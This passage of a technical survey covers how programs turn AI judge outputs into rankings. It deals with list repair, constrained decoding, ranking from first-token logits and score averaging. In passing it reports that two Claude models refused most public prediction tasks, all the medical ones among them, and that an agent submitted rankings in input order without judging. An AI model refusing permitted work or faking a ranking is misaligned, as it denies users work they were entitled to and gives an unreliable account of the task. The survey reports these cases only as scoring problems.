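The task is very different from judging answers, but the finding about list length probably applies to both. A model like this one should have little trouble with lists of five to seven answers, but the choice of model matters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same family, needed correction on 6.8% of lists of up to six candidates and failed completely on another 1.8%, while Qwen3.6-27B needed correction on 0.2%.

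When a reply was faulty, the program sent a second request with an added message that gave the reason for the failure, restated the format and showed an example line. Repeating the same prompt would mostly have produced the same faulty reply, because the judge used greedy decoding. The second request worked for nearly all failures but required extra calls on up to a third of the queries.

A judge may copy the example line, so the choice of example matters. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues always used the same rotation (3, 4, and so on up to the last number, then 1, 2) to show the format without hinting at an order. The parser would still accept a copied example as a valid ranking, but checking for replies that match the example exactly can reveal possible copying.

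When all attempts failed, the program used the ranking of a specialised recognition model, which is a much better fallback than an arbitrary input order. In answer ranking, the equivalent might be to score each answer individually. The result then no longer reflects only the direct-ranking judge, so anyone comparing methods should count those cases separately.

### When the ranking is intact but the file is not

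A parser can also be too strict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to predict the results of laboratory experiments by ranking the experimental conditions. Across 1,300 runs on public tasks and 208 on private ones, the grader rejected 97 JSON files that contained complete, readable rankings. In the 94 files from public tasks, the agent had renamed a field, such as "order", or put it at the wrong level.

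A short script recovered all the orderings without guesswork. The recovered public rankings scored about the same as valid files from the same agents. The average difference was 0.03, which could easily be chance, so a wrongly named field was not a sign of a better or worse ranking.

The grader scored each file by rank correlation and, by default, gave a rejected file −1, the same score as an exactly reversed ranking. If a tenth of an agent's files were rejected and the rest averaged 0.40, its overall average would be 0.26.

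The default penalty put Claude Opus 5 in ninth place out of thirteen, and recovering the files moved it up to second. Doubao rose from last to seventh. With the penalty, the leaderboard would have partly measured how models format their JSON. Such a test can be useful, since some programs can only read a certain format, but its results should have their own column. Tu and colleagues report the results both ways.

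A lenient parser can reasonably accept a reply that departs from the format, as long as the reply has only one possible reading. For example, it can accept a renamed field, but not a list with two Cs and no B, because it's unclear whether one of the Cs should be a B.

Refusals are harder to handle because they depend on the content of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 56% and 69% of the public tasks, including every one in medicine. Scoring refusals as −1 put both models last on the public tasks. When refusals were excluded, their averages were high, but the remaining tasks were mostly in materials science.

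Discarding failed runs can distort the results even without refusals. Another model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, left no usable file on five public tasks, and these happened to be easy. The other models scored 0.18 higher on them than on the remaining 95, so leaving them out made Kimi look slightly worse than it was. Tu and colleagues corrected for this with a simple additive model:

score = task effect + model effect

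Fitting this to all the scored runs estimates what each model would average over the full set of tasks. Kimi's average rose from 0.287 to 0.296. The correction is accurate only to the extent that the two effects are additive. If a model is unusually bad at the kind of task it fails to complete, its estimate will be too high.

### Unreadable scores and verdicts

Scored ratings and pairwise comparisons have simpler outputs, but a program may still find no score or verdict in the reply. Wang and colleagues give the answer the lowest score, 1, if the score is missing, and count a tie if the verdict is missing. These defaults keep the program running but change the results in ways that are hard to see afterwards.

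In the earlier example, the scores were C 9, E 7, A 7, B 3 and D 2. If the program can't read C's score and records a 1, C drops from first place to last. This default lowers the scores of good answers the most. If 5% of scores are unreadable at random and recorded as 1, an answer that deserves a 9 loses 0.4 points on average and one that deserves a 3 loses 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 5.7.

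The failures probably won't be random, either. A judge that writes an explanation before the score may run out of tokens more often on long answers such as E, so the low default would penalize length even if the prompt never mentions it. An answer on a sensitive subject could also receive the low default if the judge refuses to discuss the subject.

Counting an unreadable verdict as a tie pulls every judge's accuracy towards 50%, because a tie earns half a point. If 10% of verdicts are unreadable, a judge that is right on 90% of the readable ones scores 86%, and a judge that is right on 40% of them scores 41%. Refusals also get mixed in with real ties, so the number of ties no longer shows how often the judge found two answers equally good.

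It is safer to store an unreadable result as missing and report how many there were. For the first judge above, 100 pairs would contain 81 correct verdicts, 9 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones. The accuracy is 90% on the readable pairs and between 81% and 91% on all 100. If two judges' ranges don't overlap, the choice of default can't change which judge has the higher accuracy.

Wang and colleagues left items out of their reference labels when GPT-4o's pairwise judgments of the Nectar answers were invalid. A default reference label would have been worse than a default in the judge's output, because the comparison would have scored every method against a label that no judge had given.

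The smaller models often left out the brackets around a verdict, so their prompts stopped asking for them. When these models had to answer without reasoning, the program wrote the start of the reply for them, such as "Rating A:", and took the next token as the score. This removes most of the need to search the reply for a score, though the next token may still not be a number.

### Forcing a valid ranking

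Constrained decoding prevents invalid lists instead of repairing them. Before the judge picks each identifier, the program sets the logits of all tokens except the unused identifiers to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. If the answers are labelled A to E and the judge picks C first, only A, B, D and E are allowed next, and the last place goes to whichever letter is left. If identifiers take several tokens, the program has to apply the rule at every token, since "[1" could be the start of [1] or of [10].

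The list is then always complete, but parts of its order may have little basis. Suppose that after C, A and E the judge gives a probability of 0.98 to ending the reply, 0.012 to B and 0.008 to D. If the program forbids ending the reply, B's probability becomes 0.6 and D's 0.4, and the program records B above D. This may still be better than using the input order, because the judge gave B a slightly higher probability than D. But the finished list doesn't show that the judge would very probably have ended the reply after E. A program that can read the logits should also record how much probability it removed at each step.

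Diffusion language models need constraints more than ordinary models do. They fill several places at once, so two places can easily end up with the same identifier. In Liu and colleagues' *DiffuRank* experiments, only about 17% of a fine-tuned diffusion model's unconstrained lists were valid.

The constrained version compares the probabilities of every unused identifier at every empty place. It accepts the most probable pair of place and identifier, then repeatedly accepts the next most probable pair whose place and identifier are both still unused. The model then blanks out the places where it had the lowest confidence and fills them again in a later step.

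All the lists became valid, and nDCG@10 rose from 69.2 to 72.9 on the 2019 TREC test and from 65.1 to 71.7 on the 2020 test. These gains are much larger than the differences between the RankZephyr models, even though Liu and colleagues repaired the invalid lists here too, possibly because a diffusion model can repeat an identifier anywhere in the list, including the first few places, which count most.

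DiffuRank's other version, the one-step matching described earlier, treats the list as an assignment problem. Take just C, A and E, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| | C | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Second place | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third place | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Taking the most probable letter for each place gives C, C, E, which is invalid. The assignment method looks for the order π that gives the lowest total cost:

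cost(π) = −Σᵢ log P(place i, candidate π(i))

This is the same as finding the order with the highest product of probabilities. There are only six orders to check here:

| Order | Product |
|---|---|
| A > C > E | 0.096 |
| C > E > A | 0.054 |
| C > A > E | 0.045 |
| A > E > C | 0.021 |
| E > C > A | 0.008 |
| E > A > C | 0.002 |

For longer lists, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment in polynomial time, so it doesn't have to try every order.

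The winning ranking, A > C > E, is valid, but people preferred C > E > A. The assignment method moved C down to second place because C was a strong candidate for both of the first two places and A was a weak one for second. The step-by-step method, which accepts the most probable combinations one at a time, would have given C > A > E. The simple repair from the start of this section turns C, C, E into the human order, C > E > A, by dropping the repeated C and appending A. These numbers are made up to show that the assignment method can do worse than simpler ones, but on real data it did slightly better on average than the step-by-step method.

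The assignment version's formula adds up the places as if they were independent, and it can't correct a model's errors in judging the candidates. Before fine-tuning, this version's lists were always valid but still scored below Qwen3-8B's.

An agent can also produce a valid ranking without any judgment. In 22 of the *Science Prediction Universe* runs, the agent submitted the experiments in the order it received them. That order was random on the public tasks, so even a correctly formatted file of this kind has an expected score of 0 there.

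## Ranking from the probabilities of the first output token

A judge that is about to write the first identifier of its ranking has already computed a logit for every identifier. Direct ranking uses these logits only to pick the winner. First-token ranking uses all of them and skips the rest of the list:

1. Label each candidate with an identifier that is a single token, such as a capital letter.
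2. Ask the judge to name the best candidate, or to write a ranking that starts with the best.
3. Run the model up to the position where the first identifier belongs.
4. Read the logits of all the identifiers at that position and ignore every other token.
5. Sort the candidates by their logits, highest first.

Suppose a judge gives the five ice answers these logits:

| | C | A | E | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
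| Logit z | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| exp(z) | 20.09 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Probability | 0.654 | 0.241 | 0.089 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The ranking is C > A > E > B > D, which differs from the human order only in putting A above E. The model doesn't write a list, so the program has no repeated identifiers to clean up.

Temperature doesn't change this order. Neither does using logprobs instead of logits, because a token's logprob is its logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), a term that is the same for every token at the position.

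A program without access to either could run the prompt many times at temperature 1 and count how often each letter comes first. This estimates the same probabilities, but poorly for the least likely letters. The logits from one run are enough to separate B from D, but in 100 sampled runs the judge above has about a 64% chance of never naming D and about a 30% chance of never naming B.

### What the first position measures

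The probabilities in the table estimate how likely the judge is to name each candidate best. Using them to rank all the candidates assumes that a candidate's chance of coming first also determines how likely it is to come second, third and so on.

The Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, states this assumption exactly. Each candidate has a positive weight w, which here is exp(z). The model fills the places from the top, and at each place it draws one of the remaining candidates with a probability proportional to its weight. For the ice answers:

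P(C > A > E > B > D) = w_C / (w_C + w_A + w_E + w_B + w_D) × w_A / (w_A + w_E + w_B + w_D) × w_E / (w_E + w_B + w_D) × w_B / (w_B + w_D)

= 0.654 × 0.696 × 0.844 × 0.731 = 0.28

Under this model, the sorted order is the most probable ranking. Candidate i ranks above candidate j with probability wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ), whatever else is in the list, so A ranks above E 73% of the time.

Ranking candidates by their first-token probabilities can give a different order from the judge's full rankings. Suppose a judge with three candidates writes A > B > C 60% of the time and C > B > A the other 40%. The first-token probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C, so first-token ranking returns A > C > B. B comes last because the judge never puts it first, even though the judge ranks it above C 60% of the time.

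Something similar could explain why A beats E in the ice example. A judge that penalises padding will rarely pick E as best when C, its unpadded version, is available. A is very short and may win whenever the judge favours brevity. If C were removed, most of its probability might go to E. Plackett–Luce would instead divide it in proportion to the existing weights, giving A 0.70 and E only 0.26. Lists of chatbot answers often contain near-duplicates like C and E, so this problem is probably common.

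A program can test the assumption by removing the top candidate and asking the model again. If the remaining candidates keep their order, the first ranking was probably sound. Repeating this for every place would take n − 1 calls for n candidates and lose most of the method's speed.

The logits can also contain more information than the judge's choices. In practice B's logit would be finite, and the network might well give B a higher logit than it gives a plainly wrong answer. But ordinary training at that position only rewards predicting the winner, so a sensible order among the losing answers would be a by-product.

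Reddy and colleagues studied RankZephyr, a model trained only to write rankings. They compared each passage's place in the written ranking with its place when the passages were sorted by their first-token logits. The two orders agreed considerably more often in RankZephyr than in a pretrained model without ranking training. Learning to write rankings therefore also improves the order of the logits for passages not ranked first, at least for search passages.

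### Training a model for the first position

FIRST, the 2024 method that Reddy and colleagues built on this finding, trains the logits directly. They used letters as identifiers, since 26 were enough for the usual windows of 20 passages. For every pair of passages where i should rank above j, the loss compares their logits sᵢ and sⱼ at the first position:

L_rank = Σ log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)) / (rᵢ + rⱼ), over all pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ

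Here r is the correct rank. A pair's loss is close to zero when i's logit is far above j's, and it grows steadily as j's logit rises above i's. The division gives more weight to mistakes near the top, with 1/3 for the pair in places 1 and 2 and 1/39 for the pair in places 19 and 20.

With the logits from the table and the human order C > E > A > B > D, the losses for the ten pairs add up to 0.46. The pair E and A, the only one in the wrong order, contributes 0.26 of that. Training would mostly push E's logit up and A's down.

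The formula printed in the paper has sᵢ − sⱼ in the exponent, and *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* repeats it. If a higher logit means a better candidate, this formula rewards a model for putting the best passage last. The trained models rank well, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed formula.

The full training loss also keeps the ordinary list-writing loss:

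L = L_LM + λ L_rank, with λ = 10

Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 40,000 lists that GPT-4 had ranked. Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors. They then repeated the training with parts of the loss left out. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, as before, and averaged over 11 search datasets.

| Training loss | How the program gets the ranking | nDCG@10 |
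|---|---|---|
| List-writing only | Written list | 52.3 |
| List-writing and weighted ranking loss | First-token logits | 54.3 |
| The same, with equal weights for all pairs | First-token logits | 53.8 |
| Weighted ranking loss only | First-token logits | 51.7 |

RankZephyr, which had more training data, scored 53.7 with written lists. The two-point difference between the first two rows shows that the combination of training and reading method worked. Because the rows differ in both, we can't use them to measure what is lost by reading one position instead of a list.

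The reproduction makes that comparison by ranking with the same model both ways, from the list it generates and from its first-token probabilities. The next table shows average nDCG@10 over the TREC web-search tests of 2019 to 2022. The first two models were trained only to generate ranked lists. The others were trained with FIRST's combined loss, and the reproduction reports only their first-token scores.

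| Model | First-token logits | Written list |
|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | 70.02 | 75.43 |
| RankVicuna | 67.52 | 66.11 |
| Original FIRST model | 75.29 | – |
| FIRST training on Zephyr, repeated | 73.33 | – |
| FIRST training on RankZephyr | 70.66 | – |
| FIRST training on Mistral 7B | 75.63 | – |
| FIRST training on Llama 3.1 8B | 69.02 | – |

RankZephyr lost more than five points when the program read only the first position, and it did worse in all four years. If both readings used the same prompt and labels, they would agree on the winner of any given list under greedy decoding, so the loss would come from the lower ranks, where the assumption about the losers matters. RankVicuna, a weaker model trained on GPT-3.5's rankings, gained a little, perhaps because it made enough errors while writing the list that stopping early helped.

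Training a model to rank from its first-token logits closes the gap with writing out the full list. In the fairest comparison, the reproduction trained the same Mistral model on the same data with each loss. Averaged over 15 search tests, the FIRST version scored 64.7 from its logits and the list-writing version scored 64.1 from its lists. But the method works better for some models than others, as the Llama result shows. Starting from RankZephyr also gave a worse result than starting from plain Zephyr, although training to write rankings had seemed to help.

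All of these scores come from search, and nDCG@10 again says little about the order at the bottom of a five-answer list.

### How much time it saves

Reddy and colleagues reported that FIRST cut the time per query by 50%. In the reproduction, the savings were 21 to 42%, depending on the model and the test set. On TREC DL19, for example, RankZephyr's time fell from 142 seconds to 107 and RankVicuna's from 218 to 126. Reddy and colleagues did not count the time spent generating brackets around the identifiers, but that should have made their saving look smaller. Differences in hardware and software are a more likely explanation for the gap.

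Ranking from the first token saves only some of the time because the model still has to read the whole prompt. Twenty passages can run to thousands of tokens, while a written ranking of them takes perhaps a hundred. The time saved grows with the number of candidates per prompt, since the written list gets longer and the first-token output doesn't. A search system with a fixed time limit can use the saved time to rerank more passages, and on six datasets FIRST got better results this way than written lists did in the same time.

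A written ranking of five chatbot answers is only a handful of tokens, and the answers may be long, so the method is unlikely to save much time over a judge that replies with letters only. It is more useful for seeing how close the judge's choice was, because the logits provide margins that a written list leaves out.

### Using the probabilities at every place

A judge that writes a full ranking produces a new set of probabilities at each place, and these can correct some of what the first position misses. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write its list and collected the probabilities along the way. For candidates i and j, the estimated preference for i is the average of

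p_r(i) / (p_r(i) + p_r(j))

over the places r = 1, 2 and so on, up to the place where the judge writes i or j. Here p_r(i) is the probability of writing i at place r.

Take A and E, with the first-place probabilities from the table. Suppose the judge writes C and then gives E 0.55 and A 0.40 for second place:

| Place | p(A) | p(E) | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.241 | 0.089 | 0.73 |
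| Second | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.58 |

The judge writes E in second place, so the average covers only the first two places. It favours A over E, even though the judge's written list ranks E above A. The formula weights both places equally, although the first was mostly a decision about C.

The example also tests whether Plackett–Luce holds. If it did, the preference for A would be the same at every place. Instead, it falls from 0.73 to 0.42 once C is gone, so A's strength at the first place depended on C being there.

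Averaging only partly repairs the earlier three-candidate failure. The judge that prefers A > B > C 60% of the time writes A first. At first place, the judge's preference for B over C is 0 / (0 + 0.4) = 0. At second place it is 1, because this judge always writes B after A. The average is 0.5, a tie, although the judge's rankings favour B over C 60% of the time. The method uses only the probabilities along the list the judge wrote, so it leaves out what would have come after C.

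Wang and colleagues tested the averages on the same three sets of chatbot answers as the written lists. They also measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between a method's prediction for a pair and the pair's label. Predictions range from 0 to 1, though a written list can only predict 0 or 1.

| | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written list | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% |
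| Accuracy, averaged probabilities | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.9% |
| Squared error, written list | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.168 |
| Squared error, averaged probabilities | 0.087 | 0.267 | 0.133 |

The averages picked the better answer about as often as the list did, but they tended to be less extreme when the judge was wrong. That helps a program decide which pairs to send to a human. On RM-Bench, though, the labels are all 0 or 1, so predicting 0.5 for every pair would give an error of 0.25. GPT-4o's averages had a larger error than that because they often strongly favored the wrong answer.

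This version takes as long as direct ranking, because the judge has to write the list anyway.

### Finding the right position and the right tokens

Many judges don't begin their reply with an identifier. They may write "Sure", repeat "Answer:" or open with a bracket. The letters' logits at the first position then correspond to replies the judge would rarely write. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, the five letters together have at most 0.05, but sorting them still produces a complete ranking.

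In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) show that the probability of an opening word can have little bearing on whether the solution is correct. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve school maths problems and forced it to start with different words. The most probable opener had an average probability of 0.653 and led to a correct solution 87.7% of the time. The twentieth most probable had a probability of about 1 in 77,000 and still led to a correct solution 85.4% of the time. The experiment tested openers of maths solutions rather than candidate names, but a ranking program that reads the wrong token position likewise measures how the model tends to start its answers.

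The program should therefore add up the probabilities of all the identifiers at the position it reads. A total near 1 means the judge was about to name a candidate. To locate a single verdict, Wang and colleagues use the required format where they can, and otherwise take the latest position where the possible verdicts have a total probability above 0.5. In a written ranking, that fallback would find the last place in the list, so to find the first place, the program has to search from the start of the ranking.

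When a judge reasons before it answers, its first output tokens are part of the reasoning, so the useful probabilities are those at the start of the answer that follows. These are often closer to 0 or 1, and they reflect only that one line of reasoning.

**Token variants.** Most vocabularies contain both "C" and "C" with a space in front, as separate tokens. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.40 without the space and 0.01 with it, and gives C 0.30 and 0.25. A program that reads only the letters without spaces ranks A first, but the totals are 0.55 for C and 0.41 for A. The program has to add the probabilities of each letter's two tokens, not their logits.

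Matching too loosely causes the opposite problem of counting unrelated tokens. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when a model judged maths solutions. A simple prefix rule for "no" matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "not" and "November". This barely affected their results, because those tokens had almost no probability at the verdict position. Loose matching is riskier with letter labels, since a rule that accepts anything starting with "A" would count "Answer" and "As", which are both common openers. Even exact matching can't separate the label A from the article "A", or the label I from the pronoun. Asking for a format like [C] and reading the probabilities right after the opening bracket avoids most of these errors.

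**Identifiers with several tokens.** In a list of twenty numbered candidates, eleven numbers begin with 1. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the probability of "1" at the first position covers all eleven. To separate them, the program must add "1" to the prompt, run the model again and multiply the two tokens' probabilities. Labeling the candidates with letters is simpler. For longer lists, Reddy and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune a model to use other single tokens as labels.

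Leaving out the labels and reading the first word of each answer doesn't work, because A and D both start with "Ice" and C and E start with the same sentence. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of shortcut on multiple-choice questions. It scored each option by the first-position logits of the option's own words, using the logit of the first word token, that of the last, or the average or sum across the tokens.

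For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 58.9% with a written answer to 27.0% with the first-token score, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other three scores did no better. However, the first-token score beat written answers for some models without instruction tuning, apparently because those models struggled to answer in the required form.

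### Limits on access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), for example, compares the logits of "Yes" and "No" for one passage at a time, which is a form of scored rating. A provider's interface returns at most the logprobs of the most probable tokens. Gulati and Wunder give 20 per position as the typical limit in 2026.

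Some models don't return logprobs. In 2025, OpenAI's interface offered up to 20 for its ordinary chat models but none for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't return any. These limits can change with any release, so it is worth sending a test prompt to the exact model before relying on its logprobs. The test should confirm that the reply includes logprobs, that every identifier is among them, and that the identifiers' probabilities add up to nearly 1.

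The 20-token cap made almost no difference to Gulati and Wunder's yes-or-no judgments. When they recomputed their scores from only the top 20 tokens, at most 7 of 4,883 cases had neither verdict among them. Ranking is more demanding because the top 20 must include every candidate's identifier, even those of the worst candidates. Twenty slots will usually be enough for five answers, but with twenty answers, any slot taken by a spelling variant or an opening word leaves a candidate out.

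A missing token can't be more probable than the least probable token returned. If C, A and E appear and B and D don't, the program can place B and D below the other three (barring spelling variants), but it can't order B and D relative to each other. Treating them as tied is safer than using the prompt order, for the same reasons as with a written list.

Counting sampled verdicts is still possible when an interface returns no logprobs, but it takes many calls and, as the 100-run example showed, mostly identifies the leading candidates.

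### Judges that are almost certain

Modern chat models often put nearly all the probability on one token. Across the six combinations of model and test set in Gulati and Wunder's study, between 68% and 96% of the "yes" probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Kim and No found that reinforcement learning on maths problems steadily raised the probability of the most likely opening word. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B also put far more of its probability on one opening word than the base version did.

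If a judge gives C a probability of 0.9998, the other four candidates share 0.0002. Their order can still be right, because concentrating probability on C doesn't by itself reorder the logits. Small differences in probability were very informative in Gulati and Wunder's tests, which measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. For Qwen2.5 7B on school maths, the rate was 58% using the written verdict and 87% using the probability behind it. The written verdict could only divide the solutions into two groups, while the probability also ranked them within each group.

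That result is for separate solutions that each get their own verdict. It doesn't show that a judge orders the losing candidates well within a single list, where all the small probabilities come from the same token position.

Rounding can also create ties. Many programs store logits in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two weak candidates can get exactly the same logit. The program should record a tie instead of letting the sorting routine break it by label order.

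### When the first token and the text disagree

Most of the evidence against first-token readings comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers had long taken the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this letter with the answer the model then wrote. They presented survey questions with the options in ten orders and used a trained classifier to extract the model's choice from its written answer. They also ran the comparison on MMLU.

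The table gives the MMLU results. The Gemma row comes from *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024). The models were prompted to give only a single letter.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
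| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Under greedy decoding, a reply that starts with a bare letter always matches the first-token choice, so the mismatches come from replies that start with something else. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Refusals also caused mismatches, especially on the survey questions, where the mismatch rate for Llama 2 7B reached 66%. That model also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, although the first-token method still recorded a letter for each.

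The wording of the prompt also affected the mismatch. Asking the models to start with a letter reduced it on the survey questions for five of the six models. Adding an example that ended in "Answer: C" increased it. With that example, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread. A ranking prompt that shows a sample reply could similarly bias the logits towards the first letter of the sample.

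*Look at the Text* also tested the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, where the answer letter usually appears. This made the token-based answers slightly more stable when the wording changed, but the written answers were still the most stable.

All of these models are old, and the larger ones already had much lower mismatch rates. Current models follow format instructions better, so a judge told to reply with one letter will probably do so more often. However, the tests compared only the top choice. A first-token ranking can have the same top choice as the written list but differ from it everywhere below, as RankZephyr's results suggest.

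Training is one possible remedy for the weaknesses of the first-token approach, and the evidence for it is good. The FIRST models learned to encode their whole ranking in the probabilities of the first output token, and they matched models that write out ranked lists on search tests.

The other remedy is for the program to start the judge's reply with a fixed prefix, such as "Best answer: [". The next token should then be a letter rather than an opener such as "Sure". Wang and colleagues used such prefixes for their smaller judges when those had to answer without reasoning, but didn't measure how much this narrowed the gap between first token and text. Some providers don't let a program write the start of the reply.

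A prefix also changes what the program measures, because a judge that would have refused to compare the answers now has to name one. Its letter probabilities may still add up to nearly 1. To detect this, a developer can run the judge without the prefix on a sample of the prompts and have it write full rankings. The mismatch rate is the share of these prompts on which the written and first-token rankings have different winners, and the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings measures their disagreement over the whole list.

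## Scoring each answer and sorting by score

For the ice question, a scored-rating prompt could read:

> Rate the answer below for how well it answers the question. Put accuracy first and clarity second, and do not reward length.
>
> 5: correct, with a full explanation and nothing irrelevant
>
> 4: correct, with a full explanation, but padded or unclear in places
>
> 3: correct, but leaves out part of the explanation
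>
> 2: gives a wrong cause that could make something float
>
> 1: gives a cause that makes no physical sense
>
> Question: Why does ice float on water?
>
> Answer: Ice is less dense than liquid water.
>
> Reply only with the number.

The program sends this prompt once per candidate, changing only the answer. The lines from 5 to 1 are anchors, which describe what each score means. With these anchors, C should score 5, E 4, A 3, B 2 and D 1, which matches the human order. The anchors separate all five answers only because they fit these answers closely. Anchors for general use will often give several answers the same score.

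Published prompts differ in how fully they define their scores. Wang and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 9 and list the same seven criteria as in their ranking prompt, but they don't describe any of the scores, so the judge has to interpret what a 6 means. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) describes every level from 0 to 4 in its helpfulness prompt. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates research-level mathematics from 1 to 10 and mostly describes bands of scores. For instance, a 7 or 8 means "mostly correct" with minor gaps.

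More detailed instructions don't reliably help. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested three wordings with two small judges, three datasets and two scales. It measured the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and people's ranking of the same items, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The rubric wording did worse than the default in all 12 combinations of judge, dataset and scale, and the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

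In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics written for particular kinds of questions on RewardBench. The rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 84% to 95% on safety questions and from 60% to 69% on difficult chat questions, but barely changed it on mathematics and code. The judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, so the gains may not carry over fully to scoring. A safety rubric probably helps because it contains rules the judge can't infer, such as when a refusal is excessive.

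The prompt can also include a reference answer. In the same tests, a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics and code from 77% to 86%. References are riskier for open-ended questions, where a good answer may differ greatly from the reference. Son and colleagues supply no reference but tell the judge to work through the problem on its own before grading.

Rewording the prompt can change the scores a lot without changing their order much. Son and colleagues scored the same solutions with two other prompts, one using a scale from 0 to 7 and one using only a correct-or-incorrect judgment. They averaged 64 judgments per solution. For both judges they tested, the rankings from any two of the three prompts had a Spearman correlation above 0.9.

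### Scoring answers alone or together

A judge can also score several answers in one prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this with two answers, having the judge write "Rating A:" and "Rating B:", each followed by a score. They ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. The judge has already written the first score when it chooses the second, so the two scores aren't independent.

The table shows accuracy on pairs when the judges gave no explanation and the program used mean scores.

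| Judge | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, together | MT-Bench, alone | MT-Bench, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The RewardBench totals don't show that scoring two answers together helped in some categories and hurt in others. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics and code from 88.0% to 92.4%, but lowered it on difficult chat questions from 79.8% to 70.8%. Llama's accuracy on the chat questions fell from 58.8% to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. Many of these questions pair a polished answer that doesn't follow the instruction with a plainer one that does, so seeing both together may have led the models to give polish more weight.

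A judge's separate scores can disagree with its head-to-head verdicts, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes to a poorly calibrated internal scale. But a program can store and reuse separate scores. If a sixth answer to the ice question arrives, scoring it takes only one more call, and the other five scores stay the same.

### From probabilities to a score

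The mode score and the mean score both come from the judgment distribution, after the program rescales the probabilities of the numbers on the scale to add up to 1. The mode is the most probable number, and the mean is

mean = Σₖ k × P(k)

over all scores k. The two can put answers in opposite orders. Suppose the judge gives answer X an 8 with probability 0.4, a 5 with probability 0.3 and a 4 with probability 0.3, and gives answer Y a 7 for certain. X has a mode of 8 and a mean of 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.9. Sorting by mode puts X first, and sorting by mean puts Y first. The mean is easier to defend here, because 60% of the judge's probability for X lies on scores well below Y's.

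The mean also minimizes expected squared error. If a program predicts that people will give an answer the score a, its expected squared error is the variance of their scores plus (mean − a)². X's variance is 3.09, so predicting the mean, 5.9, gives an expected error of 3.09, and predicting 8 gives 7.5. As Liu and colleagues point out in *JudgeMoE*, using the judge's mean this way assumes that the judge's distribution has the same mean as the human scores. If only an exact match counts, the mode is the better prediction.

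The mean also separates answers that share a mode, which *TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem. In the earlier example, E and A both scored 7. If the judge gave E a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.3 and a 6 with 0.1, and gave A a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.1 and a 6 with 0.3, the means would be 7.2 for E and 6.8 for A.

The risk-averse mean of Wang and colleagues subtracts the downside spread, which counts only the scores below the mean:

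risk-averse mean = mean − √(Σₖ P(k) × max(mean − k, 0)²)

For X the downside spread is √(0.3 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 1.9²) = 1.15, so the score drops from 5.9 to 4.75. Y has no spread and stays at 7. The adjustment can also change which answer ranks higher. An answer that gets 9 or 6 with equal probability ranks above Y by its mean of 7.5, but below Y by its risk-averse mean of 6.44. The adjustment makes sense if a small chance of a low score means the answer may have a serious flaw.

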